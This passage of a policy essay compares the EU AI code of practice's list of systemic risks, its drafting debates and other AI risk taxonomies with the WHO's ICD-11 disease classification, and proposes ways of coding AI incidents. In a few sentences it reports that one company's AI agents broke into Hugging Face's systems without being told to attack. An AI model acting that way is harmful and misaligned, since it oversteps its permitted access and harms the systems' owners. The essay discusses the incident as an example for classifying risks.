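| Fundamental rights | Left to the procedure | One of the five types |
| Economy | Left to the procedure | Example: economic security |
| Environment | Left to the procedure | Example: the environment |
| Harms to non-humans | Left to the procedure | Example: non-human welfare |
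| Power | Left to the procedure | Example: concentration of power |
| Governance | Absent | – |
| Irreversible change | Absent as a risk | Listed as a characteristic that risks can have |

The two categories missing from the Code, governance and irreversibility, matter least. "Governance" here means that regulators fail to keep up with AI, which a developer can't discover by testing a model. Irreversibility is a property of many different harms, so the Code is arguably right to treat it as a characteristic rather than a category. The differences that matter most are the six categories left to the procedure and the parts of three others that aren't mandatory. Mass unemployment, for instance, belongs under the taxonomy's "economy", but a developer reading the Code would have to decide whether "economic security" includes it.

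The Code doesn't necessarily have six gaps, though. Uuk and colleagues adopt the Act's definition but take it to mean large-scale risks to society, which in practice drops the condition about high-impact capabilities. They also report the risks academics discuss, but don't judge whether each is plausible or important. Their categories overlap (discrimination is a violation of fundamental rights). They based this first version on a rapid review of the papers and plan to code them more thoroughly.

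### From six named risks to four

The Code's first draft, in November 2024, named six risks. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) named five, because the drafters moved automated AI research into what they then called "loss of human oversight". This did not reduce what companies had to assess. The third draft did, because the drafters removed "large-scale, illegal discrimination", leaving four risks.

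In the second draft, the drafters had considered practical criteria as well as the Act's definition: whether major international frameworks recognized a risk, whether a model's developer could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how. These criteria are sensible for a duty, but they favor risks that people already know how to measure. The drafters later removed the criteria, reasoning that they could change and might differ between companies.

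Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gave two reasons for the narrowing. They wanted to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the AI Act's definition requires. They also called the omitted risks serious but thought other rules dealt with them better. These rules include the Act's own chapters on AI systems, EU data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

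In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act, told the responsible commissioner that it "was never the intention" to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. They accused the drafters of confusing which models the Act covers with which risks developers must assess. Capabilities help determine whether the Act covers a model, but the developer of any covered model has to assess all the systemic risks, including those to rights.

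These are different questions, but the Act mentions high-impact capabilities in addressing both. The politicians quote the part of the definition about health, safety and rights but omit the condition before it. Recital 110, an explanatory passage of the Act, supports them better because it mentions harmful bias and harm to privacy when describing systemic risks. Both sides therefore have some support in the text, and only a court could settle the matter.

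*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), offers an argument that works even on the narrow reading. It cites research on African-American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If bias can grow with capability, discrimination may be specific to high-impact capabilities. One line of research on one dialect doesn't establish this for discrimination in general, but it makes the blanket exclusion hard to defend.

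CDT also doubts that other laws fill the gap, which is easiest to check with a case. Suppose a company builds a writing assistant on an advanced model, and the assistant gives worse advice to people who write in a certain dialect. It has five million users in the EU:

- The Digital Services Act's risk assessments apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeepers" and doesn't require an assessment of risks to rights.
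- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems may not cover a writing assistant. If they did, they would require the company to deal only with risks it could reduce by designing its own product differently, and it can't redesign the model.

None of these laws makes the model's developer test for the bias. An employer who rejected someone because of it might break equality law, but that law would apply only after the harm had happened, and the applicant would have to find out about it.

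Lawmakers addressed one of the omitted risks separately, in a 2026 amendment banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI supervision enters the stage of substantive enforcement"). The amendment supports the drafters' view that some risks belong in other laws, but it also suggests that the laws they relied on in March 2025 weren't enough.

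The final Code partly addressed the critics' objections. The third draft had listed the other risks "for potential consideration", whereas the final version tells signatories to draw on its examples when they compile their own list. These risks are therefore no longer quite optional. But a company can still put discrimination on its list, decide that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, and take no further steps on it.

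### Another meaning of "systemic"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also has a category called "systemic risks", alongside malicious use and malfunctions, in its division of the risks of general-purpose AI. In the report, systemic risks are broad effects on society, such as changes in the labor market, that can occur even if nobody misuses AI and every system works.

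None of the EU's four named systemic risks falls under that heading. Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation come under malicious use, and loss of control comes under malfunctions. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code, so the difference is unlikely to reflect a disagreement about what is dangerous. The report groups risks by how the harm arises, while the Act's definition depends on what a model can do and how far its effects spread.

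This difference weakens CDT's appeal to an international consensus. CDT criticizes the third draft for departing from the report's 2025 edition, which treats privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks, but a risk that is systemic in the report's sense needn't be systemic in the Act's. CDT also says the draft left out environmental risk altogether, but "risk to the environment" was on the optional list.

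Some cases, such as the Hugging Face break-in, are hard to place in the report's three-part scheme. The break-in was a malfunction in that the models did something their developer didn't want, and nobody had told them to attack. But to Hugging Face it looked much like any other cyberattack, and the report puts cyberattacks under malicious use.

Another example is a model that underrates job applicants from a certain region. If one employer uses it, that is a malfunction. If most employers in the country use it, the same people may be turned down everywhere, which is a systemic effect that no single employer caused or could easily notice. If an employer knows about the flaw and picks the model for that reason, that choice is malicious use.

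The report handles such cases by giving each subject one main section and referring readers to related ones. This works well in a report because a reader interested in AI-run cyberattacks can read both sections. It would work less well for counting incidents because someone would have to decide whether Hugging Face belongs in the first column or the second.

### What other governance documents cover

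The Code is one of many documents that set rules for AI. Researchers from MIT and CSET have classified more than 1,000 of them from AGORA, an archive of laws, standards and similar texts from the United States and other countries. They record which risks, actors, industries and stages of development each document covers (*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026). Their classification can point to risks that few governments have dealt with.

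How many risks the Code covers depends heavily on whether one counts every mention or only firm duties. Of Uuk and colleagues' 13 risk categories, the Code mentions 11 (85%) in some form as risks, but it makes only five (38%) at least partly mandatory and two (15%) wholly so.

The number of documents is also a poor measure of protection. One law with large fines may protect more effectively than fifty voluntary guidelines, but it counts once. A count based on MIT's taxonomy alone also can't show whether governments ignore harm to animals, because the taxonomy has no separate category for it. The EU's Code does list non-human welfare among its examples.

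Even an accurate low count can have causes other than neglect. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, so a country with good fraud laws may not need to mention it in its AI documents. Governments may also hold off on addressing a risk because nobody yet knows what rule would be useful. But a risk may get little attention because it is new, or because the people it would harm have no organization to speak for them.

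One can tell neglect from a sensible choice by following a realistic case through the existing laws, as with the writing assistant. If some law already gives a person or company who could prevent the harm a reason to do so, the low count is probably nothing to worry about. If no law does, and prevention would be a small burden compared with the harm, neglect is the better explanation. This takes much longer than counting documents, but a map shows where to start.

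### Fixed duties and changing risks

Companies need to know what the law expects of them before they face a fine. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine would be €600 million. Oliver and colleagues wanted developers to have "a clear understanding" of how to meet the Code's requirements. In a note to the second draft, the AI Office said systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every developer, including those who don't sign the Code. If each company wrote its own list of risks, one might test only for help with bioweapons and another only for bias, and regulators would have trouble comparing the two.

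A short list also suits the small group of companies it was written for. The experts who led the drafting assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to confine the duties to risks at the frontier of capabilities.

But naming a risk doesn't make the duty clear. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Commission's taskforce of signatories discussed how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation, one of the four named risks. A short list can also give companies false confidence. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) argues that the draft misleads developers about their obligations by omitting risks to rights. The third draft did state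 that developers remain responsible for assessing systemic risks even where the Code has no specific commitment. A company that looked only at the named risks could therefore break the law while believing it had complied.

Domino and Weedon raise a more basic objection, that no risk taxonomy is neutral. Institutions with their own incentives build it for a purpose, and its vocabulary affects which harms people notice and who has to deal with them. They argue that if a list locates risk inside the model, people will look for technical fixes and pay less attention to rights and accountability. They point to the reporting on the Hugging Face break-in, which dwelt on "rogue" and "out-of-control" AI. An independent investigation had treated governance as outside its scope, yet it described several human decisions that contributed to the break-in. OpenAI also acknowledged that an internal team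 had identified an agent from the experiment accessing the internet in May.

This is a good reason to ask who wrote a list and why. It doesn't show that the EU chose the wrong four risks, since a list that began with discrimination and privacy would also direct attention, but to different risks. The Code is also less confined to the model than Domino and Weedon's general criticism might suggest. Its sources of risk include poor security, too little human oversight and the way a company releases its model, all of which result from human decisions.

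When the Code was still a first draft, Hugging Face warned in comments titled Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* that work on the chosen categories would take resources from systemic risks with better evidence behind them. That was a reasonable concern in 2024. Since then, another company's models have broken into Hugging Face's own systems, which is fairly direct evidence for two of those categories. Evidence about AI risks can change a lot in two years, so a ranking based on past events goes out of date quickly.

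The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand" and preferred to start from who or what is vulnerable, such as children, workers or the environment. The drafters of the Code, who had used that body's interim report as one of their international reference points, don't really disagree, since they described the taxonomy in their second draft as non-exhaustive and subject to change.

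A list of duties only has to last until its next revision. The drafters recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027, with emergency updates in rare cases. *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024), from the Dutch organization ALLAI, also asked for frequent revisions, along with a method for forecasting new risks. It proposed seven additions to the list. The final Code mentions some of them among its examples, such as the environment and fundamental rights, but not the loss of jobs and skills or the danger that an AI company becomes too big to fail.

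Between reviews, a new risk can become a duty under the Code only through the procedure, which relies on companies to identify risks that will give them more work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter from November 2026 that raises a similar problem. Its signatories, who include members of the European Parliament, point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those claims. Verifying claims about the named risks mostly means repeating a company's tests, but for other risks someone at the AI Office would have to compile a list independently and see what the company had left out.

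## What disease classification offers: the example of ICD-11

The EU's code lists four risks, and its drafters expect to review the list about every two years. The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a list of about 15,000 diseases, injuries and related conditions. It began some 150 years ago as a list of causes of death. At least 120 countries have used its tenth revision, according to Harrison, Weber and colleagues in *ICD-11* (2021). Governments adopted the eleventh revision, ICD-11, in 2019.

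In its reference guide, WHO defines a classification as "an exhaustive set of mutually exclusive categories" that serves a specific purpose. The ICD is therefore meant to have no gaps or overlaps, but it doesn't follow the classical rule of dividing on one basis at a time. Some chapters group conditions by cause (infections), others by part of the body (the nervous system) or stage of life (pregnancy). The arrangement goes back to the Victorian statistician William Farr. WHO admits that it is "in some ways arbitrary" but considers it more useful than any alternative tested. Mixing bases produces overlaps, and many of the ICD's features exist to deal with them.

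### One disease with two parents

Tuberculous meningitis occurs when the bacteria that cause tuberculosis infect the membranes around the brain. WHO points out that it is both an infection and a brain disease. ICD-10 gave each disease only one place, which prevented double counting but made some diseases hard to find. *Rare diseases in ICD11* describes the remedy, an "exclusion note" in the other relevant chapters that sends the reader to the right code.

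ICD-11 separates describing diseases from counting them. Its database, the Foundation, has about 80,000 entries, and an entry can have several parents. For example, tuberculous meningitis belongs under both infections and brain diseases. *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure* acknowledges that allowing several parents violates a key precept of statistical classification.

Editors produce the lists used for counting from the Foundation, by a process called linearization. They decide which entries to include and how much detail to keep, then give each entry a single parent. On the main list, which is used to count deaths and illnesses, tuberculous meningitis appears under infections, with the code 1B11.0. Software can still display such a disease in gray under its other parent, so a neurologist can find it there.

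Suppose a hospital treats 40 patients with tuberculous meningitis, 160 with other infections and 100 with other brain diseases. The main list counts the tuberculous meningitis patients as infections, so it gives 200 infections and 100 brain diseases, for a correct total of 300. A neurologist planning staffing needs the number of all patients with a brain disease, which is 140, and can get it from the Foundation. Adding 200 and 140 would count the 40 patients with tuberculous meningitis twice.

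The choice of parent still matters. Stroke damages the brain but starts in the blood vessels, and ICD-11 moves it from the circulatory chapter to the neurological one. Harrison and colleagues think having suitable categories for stroke matters more than where they go, though they note that some people have strong views on this. Placement also changes chapter totals. If 30,000 of a country's 100,000 circulatory deaths are strokes, the circulatory total falls by 30% when the country switches to ICD-11, even if deaths from each disease stay the same. To limit such breaks in the statistics, WHO leaves most debatable conditions where they were.

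AI risk taxonomies have the same kind of overlap. AI-written disinformation belongs under both misinformation and malicious use in MIT's taxonomy, and a coder has to choose one. A database like the Foundation could record both parent categories, and its maintainers could publish a single decision about where to count it in the main list. From an exclusion note under "misinformation", readers would also learn that the category's small share leaves out deliberate falsehoods.

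### Two kinds of "other"

The ICD has two residual categories. "Other specified" is for precise diagnoses that have no category of their own, and "unspecified" is for records without enough detail to choose a category. If 50 pneumonia patients are in "other specified" and 200 are in "unspecified", more categories might help with the 50, but only better medical notes would help with the 200. MIT's causal taxonomy puts both kinds of case, and some others, into a single "other" category, so the size of that category is a weaker guide to what the taxonomy lacks.

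Some well-understood diseases end up in a residual category because they are rare. WHO considers how common a disease is, among other things, when deciding whether to give it a category. The Foundation can have 20 or more layers of detail, while the main list usually has four to six. *The rendering of human phenotype and rare diseases in ICD-11* calls the cut-off the "shoreline". A disease below it keeps its own permanent identifier, so if a hospital's software saves the identifier along with the code, researchers can later see what "other specified" contains. If an AI incident database saved only the word "other", someone would have to go back to the original reports to find out what it covered.

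Coders can also hide missing information by guessing. Before the ICD's eighth revision, they assumed that an aneurysm of the aorta (a bulge in the body's main artery) came from syphilis unless the record gave another cause. Counts of syphilis deaths therefore partly reflected this assumption, and no residual category showed how often coders had made it.

### When too many deaths have a vague cause

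An exhaustive list is of little use if most cases end up in its vaguest categories. In 2005, Colin Mathers and colleagues found that only 23 countries had death records that were more than 90% complete, used one of the two latest ICD revisions, and gave an ill-defined cause for less than 10% of deaths.

Japan's death statistics show how much vague causes can distort a ranking. Doctors there often wrote "heart failure" on death certificates to describe a patient's final state, whatever disease had led to it. In 1995, Japan introduced a new certificate with an instruction not to do this. Between 1990 and 1995, the recorded death rate from heart disease fell from 135 to 112 per 100,000 people, while the rate for strokes and related diseases rose from 99 to 118 and overtook it. Japan's health ministry attributed the fall mainly to the new instruction, which doctors had heard about in advance,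 and the rise mainly to ICD-10's clearer rules for choosing a cause.

The best way to correct an unclear death certificate is to ask the doctor, and WHO recommends sending it back with questions. When that isn't possible, statisticians can reassign the death to a more likely cause, as researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study do with entries they call "garbage codes".

Suppose a country records 500 deaths from heart disease, 300 from cancer and 200 from unknown causes. Dividing the 200 in proportion to the known deaths adds 75 to cancer, for a total of 375. But if investigators examine a sample of the unknown deaths and find that 90% were from heart disease and 10% from cancer, the better estimate adds 20 to cancer, for a total of 320. The proportional method assumes that deaths without a known cause resemble the others, which is doubtful if, for instance, most of the unexplained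 deaths were of elderly people who died at home.

This correction would be worse for MIT's causal taxonomy, in which 20% of risks have their cause coded as "other" rather than "human" or "AI". That 20% includes risks that humans and AI cause together, and dividing it between the two would count each of those risks as caused by only one of them.

### Choosing one cause of death

Most deaths involve several conditions, but the main mortality tables count each death once, under its "underlying cause". WHO defines this as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death", or the circumstances of a fatal accident or act of violence. The tables use the underlying cause because preventing it also prevents everything that follows from it.

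A doctor writes the immediate cause on the top line of the death certificate and works back, line by line, to the condition or event that started the sequence. If someone trips on a carpet, breaks a hip and dies of pneumonia, the starting point is the trip. A coder then checks for special instructions that change the starting point. When a certificate gives meningitis due to tuberculosis, the coder replaces tuberculosis with the more informative "tuberculous meningitis". If the starting point is ill-defined, such as respiratory failure, and the certificate also lists something more definite, the coder ignores the ill-defined term and selects the starting point again.

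Some results depend on the order in which the doctor lists the causes. In one of WHO's examples, the top line is pneumonia, the second is "hip fracture and heart failure", and the third lists both a trip on a carpet and narrowed heart arteries. Coders follow the first sequence that makes sense, so they take the trip as the starting point. If the doctor writes "heart failure and hip fracture" instead, they take the narrowed arteries. Critch and Tsimerman's rule for classifying the ways AI could kill nearly everyone has a similar weakness, because it puts each scenario in the first category that fits.

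The ICD limits the information lost by counting only one cause in two ways. First, coders also record the other conditions on the death certificate, so researchers can study how often heart failure and a broken hip occur together. Second, the cause they count depends on the purpose of the count. If a patient with type 2 diabetes falls into a diabetic coma and dies, coders choose the diabetes for mortality tables, because preventing or treating it would have prevented the coma. They choose the coma for hospital tables, because it was the reason for admission.

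WHO openly puts usefulness ahead of medical accuracy in some of these rules. It tells coders to follow them even when they look medically wrong, and asks countries not to correct apparent errors on their own, because their figures would no longer be comparable with other countries' figures.

### Facet analysis

The Indian librarian Shiyali Ramamrita Ranganathan developed the theory behind coding each question separately. Older library schemes tried to list every subject in advance. His Colon Classification of 1933 instead listed the elements of subjects, which librarians then combined. For example, the class number for a book about research on treating tuberculosis of the lungs with X-rays in India in 1950 has separate parts for the organ, the disease, the treatment, the means of treatment, the research, the place and the date. Ranganathan later grouped these kinds of parts, called facets,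 under five headings: personality (roughly, the main thing the subject is about), matter, energy (meaning actions), space and time.

With this method, six facets with ten values each need only 60 entries but can describe a million combinations. WHO uses it in a related classification of medical interventions, which describes each intervention by its target, action and means (such as stomach, biopsy and endoscope), though not every combination is valid.

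ICD-11 uses facets only in part. A "stem code" names the condition and can stand alone, and more than 20,000 "extension codes" add details such as severity, the side of the body or the drug involved. Extension codes overlap, so statisticians must not use them alone as categories. Coders must also use a ready-made code when one exists, rather than assemble a description from parts. If some coders used the code for a fracture of the shaft of the ulna (a bone in the forearm) and others combined "forearm fracture" with "shaft of ulna", a search for either version would miss some patients.

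ICD-11 uses three codes for an injury caused by health care: the harm, its cause, and the "mode", or how the cause led to the harm. In one example, a nurse forgets to put up the bedrails, and an elderly patient falls out of bed and breaks a hip. The harm is the broken hip, the cause is "other health care related causes", and the mode is a fall. None of the three codes records the forgotten bedrails, which the hospital could most easily have done something about. Facets record only the kinds of information their designers thought to include.

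### Coding an AI incident once

The hospital case that fitted four categories of La Malfa and colleagues' workplace taxonomy can serve as a test. An AI agent misread a chart and recommended a double dose, a nurse gave it without checking, and the hospital compensated the injured patient. Four facets would record the case like this:

| Question | Value |
|---|---|
| What human action or omission contributed? | Nobody checked the recommendation |
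| What went wrong in the system? | It misread a record |
| What was the harm? | Physical injury |
| Who suffered it? | A patient |

Each of the four facets has one value, so the incident counts once in a table of any of them. The hospital's financial loss is missing. A rule like the one for underlying causes would justify this omission, because the injury led to the compensation. A database could record the loss in a second entry, with "financial loss" as the harm and "hospital" as the victim.

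WHO gives the example of a pedestrian who falls on an uneven sidewalk and has a concussion and a broken arm. ICD-11 gives each injury its own group of codes and repeats the fall in both, so anyone who counts the codes for falls will count this fall twice. Both groups would need the same event number to show that they describe one fall.

Each question also needs "none", "other" and "unspecified" as possible answers. If a news report doesn't mention whether anyone checked the dose, the answer to the first question is "unspecified". Writing "none" would treat the missing information as evidence that people had done nothing wrong.

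ICD-11 has two more rules that AI incident databases could borrow. Coders may record that a treatment caused a harm if the notes link the two with "due to" or "resulting from", but usually not if the only link is "after", since a patient can catch pneumonia after an operation for unrelated reasons. The same caution would make sense for a report that someone became depressed after talking to a chatbot. ICD-11 also has separate codes for events that did no harm, such as giving a patient the wrong drug without ill effects. If a pharmacist had caught the double dose, coders could have used a similar code to record the near miss without adding to the count of injuries.

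### How far AI work has gone

The ICD gives medicine a common frame of reference, and Slattery and colleagues built MIT's repository to provide one for AI risks. Some incident databases already use facets. According to a review in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026), one scheme for the AI Incident Database records a system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of its failure. CSET's scheme links each harm to the AI system and to whoever suffered it, and separates actual harm from potential harm.

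Golpayegani and colleagues have gone further by building two ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of things and the relations between them that software can search. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) links the source of a risk to the risk itself, then to its consequence and its impact. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies terms for each of these. In the hospital case, the misreading might be the source, the wrong dose the consequence and the injury the impact. Because these are separate entries, a regulator could search for every system in which misread records might injure someone, whatever name each company gave the risk.

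The ontologies are meant to help companies document high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Golpayegani and colleagues worked through seven versions of the Act between 2021 and 2024, so they had good reason to make the vocabulary easy to extend. They have since merged both ontologies into the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium maintains. The ontologies leave out general-purpose AI models because the Act sets a different risk process for them, so the vocabulary isn't designed for the duties in the EU's code of practice.

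The team decided what AIRO and VAIR had to contain by writing "competency questions" that a user should be able to answer with them, such as whether a system is high-risk. These questions can test whether an ontology can record the necessary information, but not whether two companies would describe the same system in the same way. Testing that requires people to code the same cases independently.

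Parts of ICD-11 are also fairly new. Statisticians have relied on a single underlying cause of death for generations, but combining many codes to describe one condition is largely new in ICD-11. Harrison and colleagues, one of whom works for WHO, report only "promising indications" from field tests that the new coding tool makes coding more accurate and consistent. *Enhancing Australian Mortality Data to Meet Future Health Information Demands* says that methods for structuring and using groups of codes need further consideration.

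For AI risks, nobody seems to have tested the combination of a database that allows several parents, a list that counts each risk once, and a rule for choosing one cause. In a small, inexpensive trial, researchers could give the same 100 incident reports to two groups of coders, one using a flat list and the other using facets, and compare how often the coders in each group agree. Coders using facets might agree less often on the whole record, since each extra question is another chance to disagree. If two coders agree on each of four questions 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will produce identical records only 66% of the time. But they would still agree on most of the answers in most records, whereas two coders who choose different categories from a flat list have no partial agreement to record.

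### Where the comparison breaks down

Tens of millions of people die every year, and most diseases in the ICD have affected many people. The ICD's editors can use the numbers of deaths and cases to judge whether a category is too broad or rarely used. No such numbers exist for an AI takeover, and a rule that gave categories only to common events would leave it in "other specified".

The ICD's editors can add diseases that nobody foresaw. COVID-19 appeared after the release of ICD-11, and they added it easily. WHO also keeps a chapter for provisional codes in emergencies. But people had to fall ill before anyone knew that a code was missing. This delay is tolerable when the purpose is to count deaths, but not when it is to warn of a catastrophe that could happen only once.

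The difference between recording and foreseeing also affects how people should use a list. WHO doesn't allow death certificate software to prompt doctors with lists of diseases, because prompts narrow the range of diagnoses. Doctors don't need the prompts because they have the patient's history and symptoms. Someone trying to foresee AI risks has much less information, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people overlook causes that nobody mentions. Prompts are probably worth their drawbacks for forecasters, as long as they don't treat the prompts as a complete list.

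WHO also has an authority over disease classification that nobody has over AI risk taxonomies. International regulations require its member states to use the ICD. Anyone can propose a change, and changes follow a schedule, with new codes at the main levels every five years and major changes to the mortality rules every ten. MIT's team found 74 frameworks for AI risks, whose authors are free to ignore one another. The European Commission could impose a common scheme for its own purposes. A ten-year cycle would be far too slow for AI, but faster changes would make it harder to tell whether incidents had become more common or the categories had changed.

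The rule for underlying causes may be the hardest part to transfer, because it assumes a chain of events with a beginning. In the hospital case, the chain could begin with the misread chart, the nurse's habit of not checking, or a manager who gave the nurse too many patients. AI developers, hospitals and victims would each have reasons to start it at a different point. Doctors can face the same problem when they fill in a death certificate, but they have a standard form, long practice and detailed rules about which sequences to accept.

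Some AI failures have no first event. For example, driving models that learned American conventions and models that learned Indian ones could together block an ambulance even if neither kind is faulty. When a death certificate contains no acceptable sequence, the ICD's rules provisionally select the immediate cause of death. The equivalent here would be to record "blocked ambulance" as the cause, which would count the incident once but would not show how to prevent the next one. A facet for interactions between systems would be more useful.
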